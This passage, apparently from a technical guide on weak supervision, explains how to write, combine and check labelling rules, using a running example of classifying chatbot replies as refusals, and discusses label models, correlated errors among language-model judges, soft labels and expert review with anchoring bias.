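The Snorkel tutorial makes the same comparison on real comments. A spam rule that matches "check" covers 25.8% of them, and one that matches "check out" covers 21.4%. The comments that only the broader rule catches include spam, such as "Check my channel, please!", but also non-spam from people who "check back often" to push up the view count. The tutorial settles on a regular expression that allows other words between "check" and "out", which covers 23.4%.

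Conflicts between rules are worth reading one by one. In the invented sample, Rules B and C conflict on ten replies. Rule C is right about seven, which are lists of instructions that happen to contain "I can't". The other three are refusals followed by a list of alternatives. The team could fix most of these conflicts by having Rule B ignore quoted text and anything after the second sentence.

Bad rules can still have a low conflict rate. The team's original rules, for example, could never conflict because they could only return "refusal". The rate also depends on the denominator chosen. Snorkel's documentation describes an option to divide conflicts by overlaps, which would raise Rule A's rate from 1.2% to 7.5%.

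A rule's precision is meaningful only relative to how common the class is. Since 70% of the replies are not refusals, a rule that labelled random replies "not a refusal" would have a precision of 70%. Rule B labels refusals, and its precision of 72.5% is much better than the 30% that random guessing would give.

Small counts can also mislead. Rule A was right 39 times out of 40, so its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 87% to nearly 100%. A rule that fires four times and is right each time might be right only half the time in general. The estimate is also too high if the author wrote the rule after reading the replies used to test it. An easy remedy is to run each rule on the unlabelled replies and read a sample of 50 that it labels.

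### Revising the rules

The best-documented revision is Zhang and colleagues' work on ChemProt, which sorts relations between chemicals and proteins in scientific abstracts into ten types. It already had a set of keyword rules from earlier researchers. Zhang and colleagues read 250 labelled examples, took advice from a neuroscience PhD student who knew the chemistry and biology, and made several changes:

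- They put spaces around or before some keywords, because "not" was firing on words like "notable".
- They dropped the rule for "induce", which was too general.
- They recorded where the chemical and the protein stood in each text, and changed seven rules to use the distance between them.

On the test set, precision rose from 0.55 to 0.63 and coverage fell from 0.86 to 0.81. This was a good trade, because multiplying the two shows that the share of all items with a correct label rose from about 47% to 51%, while the share with a wrong one fell from about 39% to 30%. This rewrite doubled the crossover point as measured by F1, though the gain in accuracy was smaller. Zhang and colleagues did not test the changes separately, so it isn't clear how much the student's advice contributed, and a programmer could have thought of the spaces without it.

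Software can do some of the revising. RuleCleaner, the tool that Li, Gilad and colleagues built, starts from a small set of labelled examples. It looks for the fewest changes to the rules' labels on those examples that would make each rule accurate enough and give each example enough votes, most of them correct. It then adds conditions to the rules to produce those changes. For example, the "star" rule gets a test for the word "one" and labels the review negative if the word appears.

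With 150 examples or fewer, the repairs improved the combined labels on eight of nine datasets. However, half of the examples were cases that the combined rules had got wrong, and a team needs a larger labelled set to find such cases. The gain also depended on how the tool combined the rules. With majority vote, accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.0%, and the large gains came with label models that had done much worse before the repairs. The repaired rules are also harder to read. With 40 examples, the average repaired rule for spam text messages had about 25 tests and outcomes, whereas the original was a single list of words.

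### Precise rules or broad ones

A precise rule that often abstains leaves many items unlabeled, while a broad rule labels more items but gets more of them wrong. Abstaining is usually better as long as other rules cover each class.

Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, ran their rule-generating system, EXPONA, with and without letting rules abstain. Abstaining raised the final classifier's F1 from 78.2 to 87.0 on YouTube spam, from 79.6 to 82.7 on news topics and from 59.6 to 61.7 on financial comments. Total coverage was 100% either way, because when one rule abstained, another always gave a label. A team with only three rules would have to give up some coverage for the same benefit.

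Polar labelling takes abstaining further and labels only the cases near the two ends of a scale. Wagholikar, Estiri and colleagues (2020), in *Polar labeling*, tried it on the health records of 38,023 patients for six diseases, including asthma, epilepsy and hypertension. They counted how often the billing codes for a disease appeared in each patient's record and took the logarithm, because a few patients have very high counts. They set a cut-off at α standard deviations above the mean for patients with at least one code. Patients above it became positive examples, patients with no codes or almost none became negative examples, and the rest got no label.

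They then trained models on 8,000 of these silver labels and compared them with models trained on about 263 patients whose charts a nurse practitioner had read. Two types of model were tested, and each did as well or better with silver labels on five of six diseases. The exception was depression for one type and breast cancer for the other. This is good evidence that billing codes can replace a few hundred chart reviews, but there was only one reviewer, so there was no way to check the gold labels.

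When Wagholikar and colleagues varied α from −3 to 3, the best value for most diseases was between −0.5 and 0.5, which puts the cut-off close to the average patient with the code. A high cut-off leaves fewer patients to train on, and those patients have long histories of the disease. Even with a moderate cut-off, the models may miss newly diagnosed patients, who have few codes. This is a general risk of training only on clear cases.

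The astronomy rules of Crossland and colleagues were strict about positive examples but not negative ones. They flagged only 1,612 of about 142,000 papers that had both an abstract and a conclusion, and any of the others could serve as a negative example. In the hand check of 200 abstracts, half of them flagged, the rules were right on 88 of the 100 flagged papers but only about 75 of the others, or 82% overall. Roughly a quarter of the "negative" papers therefore did report a new measurement.

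The rules' 78% recall on this sample is therefore misleading, because flagged papers made up half the sample but only about 1% of the collection. If a quarter of the unflagged papers report a measurement, the rules found about 1,400 such papers and missed about 35,000, a recall of around 4%. The trained network still outperformed the rules despite these errors, but it would have been safer to write rules for negative papers too, such as ones that identify reviews.

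The hypothetical team has the same choice for the 110 of its 250 replies that its three rules leave unlabelled, 16 of which are refusals. Treating all 110 as "not a refusal" adds 16 wrong labels, while leaving them out of training adds none.

How strict a rule should be also depends on what the labels are for. Crossland and colleagues collected published values of the Hubble constant, which describes how fast the universe is expanding. Their first rule took the number nearest to the constant's name and found 1,730 values in 1,324 abstracts. Many were close to zero, often section numbers or digits from equations, and others were exactly 50 or 100, which astronomers often assume for convenience. Accepting only numbers with an uncertainty and the right units left 295 values from 225 abstracts, and reduced the number outside the range of their plot from 93 to one. The stricter rule suits a study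 of measurements, but not a search for every paper that mentions the constant.

### Rules written by language models

Language models can produce rules much faster than people can. DataSculpt (Guan et al., 2023) prompts a language model with a description of the task, a few worked examples and one unlabelled item. The model returns a label and the keywords or regular expressions that point to it. DataSculpt repeats this for 50 items, then removes invalid patterns, rules with an accuracy under 60% on a labelled validation set, and rules that agree with an existing one on more than 95% of the items that either labels.

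These filters automatically pass any rule that never fires on the validation set, so the rarest patterns go unchecked. A 60% threshold is also too low when one class is common. In the refusal example, a rule that labelled random replies "not a refusal" would pass. The language models also tended not to produce rules for a class defined by the absence of something, such as "this chemical does not cause this disease". Guan and colleagues therefore gave every unlabelled item in such tasks a default class, the same shortcut the hypothetical team took.

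Language models also choose keywords that sound right but don't fit the data. Li, Gilad and colleagues found a generated rule for text messages that treated "call" and "message", among other words, as signs of a genuine message, although both are common in spam. For the 31 product categories used by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o's rules covered 99% of reviews but were right only 26% of the time, while the human-written rules covered 63% and were right 70% of the time.

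Keyword rules also miss what people only imply. Lam and colleagues cite a Yelp review complaining that a business was closed to the public while its storefront still listed opening hours. Neither DataSculpt nor another earlier system had a rule that matched the review, because it contained no phrase like "terrible" or "rude staff".

EXPONA tries to fix this by adding other kinds of rule. GPT-4.1 writes the keyword rules, and small classifiers trained on a few labelled items serve as further rules, which abstain when their confidence is low. The system discards any rule less than 90% as accurate as the best of its kind and generates more, up to 20 of each kind. On one dataset, going from 20 to 40 of each kind raised coverage to 99.7% but made the labels worse.

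Lam and colleagues also trained a small network directly on the labelled items that the systems used to build and filter their rules, about 1.5% of each dataset. The network beat classifiers trained on DataSculpt's labels on ten of eleven datasets. EXPONA beat the network on ten, usually by only one to four points, and tied on the other. This comparison takes a few minutes and is worth running before generating rules.

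Better language models may make little difference here. On film reviews, the labels scored 82.8 when GPT-5 wrote the keyword rules, 82.7 when GPT-4.1 did, and about 79 and 80 with two small open models. That is only one dataset, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but there is a limit to how well a keyword list can label text, no matter who writes it.

Language models are still useful for suggesting wordings. The hypothetical team could ask one for fifty ways a chatbot might decline a request, and for signs that a reply is a real answer, since the team needs rules for both classes. It should then run each suggestion on the unlabelled replies and read a sample of the replies it matches. This checking will take much longer than generating the rules.

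## Combining rules that disagree

The hypothetical team now has dozens of rules, and many replies get votes from several of them, not always for the same label.

### Majority and weighted votes

Majority vote gives each item the label with the most votes. It needs no gold labels, but it often ties when only a few rules label each item. On seven replies in the development sample, Rule B voted "refusal", Rule C voted "not a refusal" and Rule A abstained. The team should leave tied replies out of training, because a label picked at random would be wrong half the time.

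Majority vote also counts a poor rule's vote as much as a good one's. Suppose the team has three other rules that label every reply and are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that half of the replies are refusals and that each rule is equally accurate on both classes. If the 90% rule votes yes (a refusal) on a reply and the other two vote no, majority vote labels the reply "no".

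Weighted voting takes the accuracies into account. If the reply is a refusal, the 90% rule is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.108. If it isn't, the same votes have a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042. The probability that the reply is a refusal is therefore 0.108 ÷ (0.108 + 0.042) = 0.72.

This calculation amounts to a weighted vote in which a rule with accuracy *a* has a weight of ln(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*)). The weights here are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. Since the first exceeds the sum of the other two, the weighted vote always gives the 90% rule's label and is right on 90% of replies, against 83% for majority vote. The weaker rules affect only the probability assigned to that label, which ranges from 0.97 when all three agree to 0.72 when the 90% rule is outvoted.

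### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The team can measure each rule's accuracy on the development sample, while a label model estimates it from how often the rules agree. That estimate depends on the assumption, also used in the multiplication above, that the rules err independently given the true label. Among true refusals, for example, one rule's error on a reply must not change the probability that another rule also gets it wrong.

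*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often each observer contributing to a patient's record makes mistakes when the true answers are unknown. Its expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between estimating the answers and estimating each observer's error rate. Applied to rules, the algorithm usually starts with majority-vote labels and measures each rule's accuracy against them. It then uses those accuracies in a weighted vote to update the labels, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

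In the invented example, the first round estimates the rules' accuracy at 85%, 81% and 73%. It ranks them correctly but overestimates the weaker rules because their own votes count towards the majority. Further rounds slowly move the estimates towards 90%, 70% and 60%.

The 2016 method of Ratner and colleagues, on which Snorkel builds, adds the option for a rule to abstain. It estimates each rule's accuracy and coverage (the share of items it labels) by finding the values that make the observed votes most likely, summing over both possible labels for each item. The proof that this works assumes that each rule labels 30% to 50% of the items and is right 80% to 90% of the time. The group's later rules for chemicals and diseases had an average coverage of only about 5%.

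*Fast and Three-rious* (2020), the paper behind the FlyingSquid software, replaces the search with a formula. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interactive Weak Supervision with FlyingSquid*, explain that the method needs at least three rules that err independently. For each pair, the team counts the share of replies on which the two rules vote the same way and subtracts the share on which they differ. For rules with accuracies *a* and *b*, this agreement score should be (2*a* − 1) × (2*b* − 1). The invented rules give:

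| Invented example: pair of rules | Same vote | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 66% | 0.32 |
| 90% and 60% | 58% | 0.16 |
| 70% and 60% | 54% | 0.08 |

Multiplying the two scores that involve the 90% rule and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves only that rule's own term, squared:

√(0.32 × 0.16 ÷ 0.08) = 0.8, so *a* = (1 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 90%.

The same steps give √(0.32 × 0.08 ÷ 0.16) = 0.4, or 70% accuracy, and √(0.16 × 0.08 ÷ 0.32) = 0.2, or 60% accuracy. Two rules would not be enough, because there would be one score and two unknown accuracies. Rules that were right 10%, 30% and 40% of the time would produce the same three scores, so the team also has to assume that its rules are mostly better than guessing.

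Using the formula, FlyingSquid fitted its label model in 0.07 seconds on a task of finding adverts in television footage, while an earlier version of Snorkel took 266 seconds, according to Fu and colleagues.

However, small agreement scores are hard to measure. With 250 replies, the margin of error is larger than the 0.08 in the table. With 10,000 replies it is about 0.02, but only replies that both rules label count towards these totals. Two unrelated rules that each cover 5% of replies would both label only about 25 of the 10,000.

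The formula also fails on Rules A, B and C. Rules A and B can only return "refusal" and Rule C can only return "not a refusal", so where they overlap, A and B always agree with each other and always disagree with C, regardless of their accuracy. The formula then estimates every rule's accuracy as either 100% or 0%. The team could instead treat firing and abstaining as the two possible votes and estimate how often each rule fires on each class.

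### When rules share their mistakes

Suppose the team replaces its 60% rule with an exact copy of the 70% rule. The copy always agrees with the original, so their score is 1, and each has a score of 0.32 with the 90% rule. The estimate for the 90% rule becomes √(0.32 × 0.32 ÷ 1) = 0.32, or an accuracy of 66%. The estimate for both the 70% rule and its copy is √(0.32 × 1 ÷ 0.32) = 1, or an accuracy of 100%.

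| Invented example | True accuracy | Estimate with three independent rules | Estimate with a copied rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% rule | 90% | 90% | 66% |
| 70% rule | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Third rule | 60%, then 70% as a copy | 60% | 100% |

The weighted vote would now match the copied rule on every reply, labeling 70% of replies correctly but marking every label as certain. Majority vote would also label 70% correctly, because the copied rule has two of the three votes, but without the false certainty.

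The formula can go wrong even when the rules aren't identical. If the original 70% and 60% rules shared a trigger and voted the same way on 66% of replies, instead of 54%, their score would be 0.32. The formula would then rate the 70% rule at 90% and the 90% rule at 70%.

Rules A and B already have this problem, because any reply that contains "I can't help with" also contains "I can't". On three replies in the development sample, both voted "refusal" and Rule C voted against it. Based on the sample's counts, the probability of a refusal is 85% given only the votes of Rules A and C. Counting Rule B's vote as separate evidence raises it to 97%, although Rule B always fires when Rule A does and so adds no information.

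In *Generation of Silver Standard Concept Annotations from Biomedical Texts*, Oellrich, Collier and colleagues (2015) ran four systems that mark medical concepts on four collections of text, then combined their output into silver labels using the CALBC project's two-system rule. In three of the collections, cTAKES and NCBO Annotator matched the silver labels best. In the research abstracts, for example, their F1 scores against those labels were 74% and 54%, while MetaMap and BeCAS scored 17% and 4%.

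This was partly because the systems followed different conventions. BeCAS marks only the longest phrase that names a concept, while the others also mark shorter phrases within it, so BeCAS's annotations rarely matched another system's.

One collection, of clinical notes, also had gold labels. With sentence-level matching, MetaMap had an F1 of 64% against the silver labels and cTAKES 57%, but against the gold labels MetaMap scored 7% and cTAKES 17%. A silver corpus built from only cTAKES and NCBO Annotator scored 33%, compared with 27% for one built from all four systems. The lean towards cTAKES was partly justified, but two of the four systems did not improve the corpus overall, and even the best combination matched the gold labels poorly.

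Rules can also make errors on the same items even when they share no code, because some items are hard for all of them. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The true label was the majority opinion of 100 people.

Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*), where *k* is the number of voters and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the estimate is 2.18 votes. Adding more similar models can't raise it above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6.

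Majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single model on 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, majority vote would have reached about 94%. On two other datasets the best model beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one, even with access to the gold labels. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, which could inflate the shared errors, but a separate task on which the panel did well gave a similar result of 2.0 votes. A team that uses several language models as rules should expect much less benefit than it would get from the same number of independent rules.

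Even when every rule's exact accuracy is known, treating copied rules as independent can produce the wrong label. Suppose a 90% accurate rule votes yes, while a 70% accurate rule and two copies of it vote no. If the copies are counted as independent, the probability of yes is 41%, so the label is "no". If the 70% rule is counted once, the probability is 79% and the label is "yes". *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves more generally that, even if every judge is better than chance, a method that assumes independence can keep making errors at a fixed rate however many judges are added, because it treats shared mistakes as strong evidence. The paper's alternative method estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together. It did better than the standard methods in tests with six language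 models on relevance, toxicity and summary quality.

Modelling the dependencies between written rules is riskier. Ratner and colleagues let users declare these dependencies, for example that one rule fixes another's mistakes. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) tested this in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, using 135 rules that each matched a word or a pair of words in film reviews, and 85 rules for telling professors' biographies from teachers'. Many pairs of rules were obviously related, such as those for "worth" and "not worth", or "recommend" and "highly recommend". They used the true labels to rank the dependencies by strength and added them to the label model, strongest first.

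On the film reviews, adding the strongest few dependencies improved the trained model's ranking score by less than half a point. Adding more than a handful worsened the score on both tasks, by up to 8 points compared with ignoring dependencies. Using software to infer the dependencies from the votes also worsened it. Rühling Cachay and colleagues suspect that the rules were nearly independent, so most of the extra terms only added noise.

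Removing the overlap from the rules themselves is safer. The hypothetical team can make Rule B abstain whenever Rule A fires, and merge rules that match variants of the same phrase. Using rules that rely on different kinds of evidence also helps. In *SALUS*, votes from rules of the same kind had an average correlation of 0.567, compared with 0.081 for rules of different kinds. Two accurate rules will also agree often, so a high correlation doesn't prove that they share mistakes. The team should check on its development sample whether the rules are wrong about the same replies.

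### How much label models help

In practice, label models often do no better than majority vote. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on silver labels combined in four ways and then fine-tuned them on gold labels. These are their results with roughly 200 gold labels per task (254 for the voice requests), as macro F1 for the unfair clauses and accuracy for the others, all in percent:

| Method of combining the rules | Unfair clauses (Claude9) | Chemical relations (ChemProt) | Voice requests (MASSIVE, 18 types) |
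|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 58.2 | 68.5 | 84.5 |
| Dawid-Skene | 57.2 | 65.4 | 83.6 |
| Snorkel | 55.7 | 64.9 | 84.5 |
| FlyingSquid | 35.2 | 64.0 | 81.8 |
| No silver labels | 34.7 | 58.5 | 82.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that majority vote and Dawid-Skene did best overall. Most of the differences between the top three are small, and some are within the variation between runs. FlyingSquid did clearly worse, and on two of the tasks its labels were nearly useless. In the repair experiments described in the previous section, some label models also did much worse than majority vote until the rules were fixed.

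One reason is that all these methods give the same label to an item with a single vote, and sparse rules leave many such items. When an item has several votes, the estimated weights have errors, and rules with overlapping triggers make those errors worse.

Label models do better when the rules are dense and draw on different evidence. On three video tasks, classifiers trained on FlyingSquid's labels scored about the same as or better than those trained on labels from the slower version of Snorkel. On two of these tasks, FlyingSquid's labels scored higher than the classifier trained on them, because the rules relied on good object detectors. For finding rallies in tennis broadcasts, the labels had an F1 of 87.3% and the classifier 82.8%.

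*SALUS* used Snorkel's label model to combine 44 rules and found wrong benchmark answers with an F1 of 89.0%, the same as a majority vote of the four language models whose answers the rules used. An ordinary label model assigns each source a single accuracy for all questions, but *SALUS* then learned which language model to trust on each kind of question. This raised F1 to 91.9%, but only to 89.6% when the training data excluded the test questions, so most of the gain may not carry over to new questions.

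The hypothetical team should start by merging its overlapping rules and taking a majority vote. It can then try weighting the rules based on their accuracy in its development sample, and try a label model if it has many rules that often overlap. The team can't tell which method works best from how much the rules agree, but it can find out by testing the methods on the gold validation items.

### Soft labels and how far to trust them

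A label model outputs a probability, which the team doesn't have to round. Lam and colleagues give the example of an item labelled (0.8, 0.2), meaning an 80% chance that it belongs to one class and a 20% chance that it belongs to the other. Researchers call this a soft label, and a yes or no a hard label.

Training normally penalises the model for giving a low probability to an item's label. With a soft label of 0.72 for "refusal", the penalty is 0.72 times the penalty for a refusal plus 0.28 times the penalty for a non-refusal. This total is smallest when the model gives "refusal" a probability of 0.72, so training doesn't push the model towards certainty on a doubtful reply.

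The team could also use the probabilities to drop doubtful replies. In the example with three independent rules, the other two outvote the 90% rule on 15% of replies. Dropping those replies raises label accuracy from 90% to 93%, but the model then trains only on clearer cases.

Both uses depend on accurate probabilities. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* describes a team that accepts every label with a predicted probability above 0.9 when only 60% of those labels are correct. In the copied-rule example above, a label model would similarly give a probability of 1 to labels that are right 70% of the time.

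The paper's method avoids the independence assumption. It starts from the team's bounds on properties of the rules, such as their error rates, and considers every way of assigning label probabilities to the items that fits both these bounds and the observed votes. For any group of items, it then finds the lowest and highest possible share with a given label, and these form the confidence interval. If the bounds on the rules are correct with 95% probability, the intervals for all groups are simultaneously correct with at least 95% probability. The method can also produce a single prediction for each item, chosen to do as well as possible in the worst case.

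Suppose the team knows the exact accuracies of the three invented rules but not whether the rules err independently, and wants to know how often the 90% rule is right when the other two outvote it. Let *t* be the share of all replies on which all three rules are wrong. The accuracies and the vote counts imply that the 90% rule is outvoted and wrong on 3% + *t* of replies, and that *t* is between 0 and 3%. The rule is outvoted on 15% of replies, so it is wrong on 20% to 40% of those, and the probability that its label is right is between 0.60 and 0.80. If the rules erred independently, *t* would be 1.2%, which gives the earlier figure of 0.72.

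The interval is this narrow only because the accuracies are exact. If the team knew them only to within five percentage points, the interval would run from 0.27 to 1, which is too wide to be useful. For replies on which all three rules agree, it would still be 0.79 to 1. The team can therefore train on the unanimous replies with some confidence and send a sample of the others to an expert.

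## Expert review of borderline and technical cases

After the rules label a batch of replies, an expert can read some of them and correct the labels. At a minute each, 500 replies take a little over eight hours, so the team has to choose which ones the expert reads.

### Which replies to review

Suppose the hypothetical team's rules mislabel 950 of 10,000 replies, as its first set of rules did. The rules conflict on 1,000 of the replies, including 400 of the mislabeled ones.

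| Invented example: replies the expert reads | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| 500 with conflicting votes | 200 |
| 500 drawn at random from the whole batch | 48 |
| 400 with conflicting votes and 100 drawn at random from the rest | 166 |

Reading the replies on which the rules' votes conflict corrects about four times as many errors as reading the same number at random. But the other 550 errors are in replies where all the votes agreed, often because only one rule voted. An expert who read all 1,000 conflicts would still leave 5.5% of the batch mislabeled, and the votes would not reveal those errors.

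Including 100 random replies in the expert's review would mean 34 fewer corrections, but it would let the team estimate the error rate of the other 9,000 replies. The expert would find about six errors in the random sample, which would put that rate somewhere between 3% and 12%. The errors may also share a cause. If four of the six were refusals that thank the user and then change the subject, the team would know that its rules miss this kind of refusal, and a new rule could fix far more than 34 labels.

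Replies on which every rule abstains have no silver label to correct, but reading them can uncover refusals that the rules miss. If refusals are as common among these replies as in the development sample, an expert who read 100 of them would find about 15 refusals without "I can't" or "I cannot". A model trained only on the rules' labels has few such examples to learn from.

After training a first model, the team can also review the replies that the model gives a probability near 50%, many of which will be borderline cases. This is a poor way to find wrong silver labels, though, because a model that has learned a rule's mistake often gives the wrong label a high probability.

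Another source of difficult cases is disagreement between language models. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, had six models from different companies label 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions. They scored the disagreement on each utterance as

*D* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p* ÷ log₂ *n*,

where *n* is the number of models, *p* is the share of them that chose a given label, and the sum runs over the labels chosen. *D* is 0 when all six models agree and 1 when all six choose different labels. A five-to-one split scores 0.25 and a three-to-three split 0.39. With only two classes the score can't go above 0.39, so the hypothetical team should rank its replies by the score and not borrow a cut-off from a task with more classes.

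Disagreement can expose mistakes in human labels too. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators labelled more than 10,000 texts for what they revealed about the speaker, and an expert later re-read a set chosen because of disagreements. The annotators' precision was above 0.9 for eight of nine labels, but their recall was often only about 0.5. Recall in the whole collection was probably higher, since the expert re-read the cases most likely to contain omissions. Still, people labelling large batches seem to miss correct labels more often than they add wrong ones.

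Technical replies need a separate route to expert review, because the rules and a language model may agree on a wrong label. If the chatbot gives a laboratory procedure but omits an essential step, Rule C matches the numbered lines and a language model may classify the answer as complete. The team can select such replies by topic, for example with a list of chemical and medical terms, and send a sample to someone who knows the subject.

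Cook and Klawa (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, propose a general rule for this kind of choice, which is to label an item only if the expected improvement in the model, divided by the cost of the label, exceeds a threshold. Their example is a set of aerial images for detecting rare aircraft. A half-hidden surveillance plane that the model took for a cargo plane goes to an expert, while a clear picture of an airliner doesn't. Nobody can measure the improvement from one label in advance, so they estimate it from signs such as uncertainty, rarity and past errors. It is a sensible way to think about the choice, but not a calculation that anyone can really carry out. (Klawa works for a labelling company.)

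### Criteria and second readers

Experts need a written definition that settles borderline cases, such as whether an explanation that leaves out the quantities counts as a refusal. Defining a refusal as a reply that "withholds the main thing the user asked for" settles this for most replies, at least, whereas "the chatbot declined to help" is too vague to settle it.

A small pilot will show where a definition is unclear. For *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026), annotators looked in peer reviews for bias related to the language a paper studied. They began with a general definition of bias, used a first round to collect recurring patterns and edge cases, and then wrote working definitions of each label. One label, "needs context", was for comments that nobody could judge from the extract alone. The hypothetical team could add a "can't tell" label for the same reason. Without it,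 experts will guess, and the team won't know which labels are guesses.

*Thomson* (2026) recommends screening a draft guideline against a checklist of common weaknesses before any expert uses it, since the same weaknesses turn up in every field. This advice comes from practice rather than an experiment, but it takes little effort to follow.

Experts should also mark the words that decided each label. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, annotators labelled whole sentences. The researchers struggled to assess the labels because they couldn't tell which part of a sentence an annotator had reacted to, or whether the annotator had counted implied opinions.

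Two experts should independently read at least some of the replies. Having both read all 500 doubles the work, so they could instead read the same 100 and split the rest if they agree well. When they disagree on a reply, they can discuss it or ask a third expert to decide, which is known as adjudication.

Agreement with the final labels overstates how reliable annotators are. In the peer review study, five annotators matched the final labels with an average kappa of 0.79, but those labels came from a majority vote that included their own votes, with adjudication only where disagreement was high. Agreement between two annotators who have not seen each other's labels is a better measure.

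### Whether to show the silver label

People who see a suggested label before they judge an item tend to favour it, an effect called anchoring. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in an experiment with 410 online workers. In the main part, workers labelled 200 quotes from conversations about vaccination and community support in New York, using a list of 20 themes. Five people read each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels, either as text or already highlighted in the form.

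The groups chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they had them. All five workers agreed on 38% of GPT-4's labels when the themes were already highlighted, compared with 8% when they were not. The number of quotes under one theme, that people had based their decision on data, rose from 4 to 19.

The suggestions also distorted the measurement of GPT-4. The same GPT-4 answers had an F1 of 0.47 against labels made without suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The workers were no faster with suggestions, though they spent part of their time answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

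The unaided labels aren't necessarily correct. The workers often disagreed with each other, and unaided readers may have overlooked some of the added themes. The experiment shows that suggestions change the labels substantially, but it can't show how much of that change introduced errors.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, used a task with known answers. They asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and said whether it was correct. The researchers had planted the errors themselves, so they could see which kinds people caught:

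| Type of error in the pre-filled figure | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two digits swapped | 82% |
| Figure for the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that broke the written definitions | 31% |

The definitions were at the bottom of every screen. This pattern is worrying for the hypothetical team. An expert will notice that "refusal" is the wrong label for a complete recipe, but may accept "not a refusal" for a reply that explains the principle and leaves out the quantities. The team needs an expert for cases like the second, where the label depends on the definition.

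Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They accepted more wrong figures than the other half, probably because accepting was less work, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so overall accuracy was about the same (68% against 66%). A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. All the workers saw pre-filled figures, so the experiment shows how well people check them but not whether they would have done better without them.

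Both experiments used crowdworkers. Specialists may be harder to sway, a question that Schroeder and colleagues leave to later work.

The evidence from other labelling projects is mixed. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech that combines text and images, annotators labelled 500 new items without the model's hints. Agreement between annotators (kappa) was 0.57, compared with 0.59 with hints. If the hints had pulled annotators towards the same labels, agreement should have been clearly higher with hints, so this is mild evidence against strong anchoring. But the annotators had already worked with the hints, and the study did not compare the labels with the hints directly.

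In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people segmenting and labelling ambiguous videos accepted only 24% of the model's pre-filled segments unchanged. They moved boundaries, changed labels, and split or merged segments, but never deleted one. They may have kept the model's structure where an unaided person would have built a different one.

Pre-filled labels can also lead reviewers to miss what the labels omit. *A dataset of 200 structured product labels annotated for adverse drug reactions* reports that its annotators chose not to use an available tool that could mark likely reactions in advance, because they feared missing reactions it had not marked and losing time on ones it had marked wrongly.

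A safer method is to hide the silver label until the expert has judged the reply, as the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* did with model output. If the two differ, the expert looks again and keeps or changes the judgement, and the team records both the first and final judgements. This adds little time for chatbot replies, since the expert spends most of the minute reading. The team should also shuffle the conflicts together with the random replies, because an expert who knows a reply was chosen because the rules disagreed will expect something to be wrong with it.

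### When experts disagree

Qualified experts can disagree even when they read independently and follow clear instructions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages. They used a five-point scale to rate eight aspects of each reply, including the severity of possible harm, empathy, and whether the chatbot was clear about its limits. Beforehand, they spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together.

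Jafari and colleagues measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight aspects, and values under 0.40 usually count as poor. Raters disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm, where ratings were an average of 0.60 points from the mean, than about replies on attention deficit disorder, where the average was 0.46. That gap is statistically clear but small on a five-point scale, and replies that might reinforce hallucinations drew about as much disagreement as those on suicide.

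The psychiatrists disagreed most about the chatbot's limits because, as interviews showed, they applied different standards. One gave a high rating only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it did not claim to offer therapy and suggested professional help. In 163 of the 170 cases where the more lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one gave a 2, and averaging those ratings gives a 3, which matches neither standard.

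Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies and that neither averaging nor adding raters can resolve it. Some of it looks easier to settle. Whether a reply must contain an explicit reminder is a matter of definition, so a team could decide it in writing and check replies with a keyword rule. The psychiatrists might still think the decision wrong, but they would label replies the same way.

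The low correlations also overstate the disagreement a little. The strict psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies on that aspect, and when ratings vary this little, the correlation will be low even if raters are only a point apart. Three raters are also too few to show how common each view is among psychiatrists. The study does show that a short calibration session won't produce agreement when the experts want different things from the chatbot.

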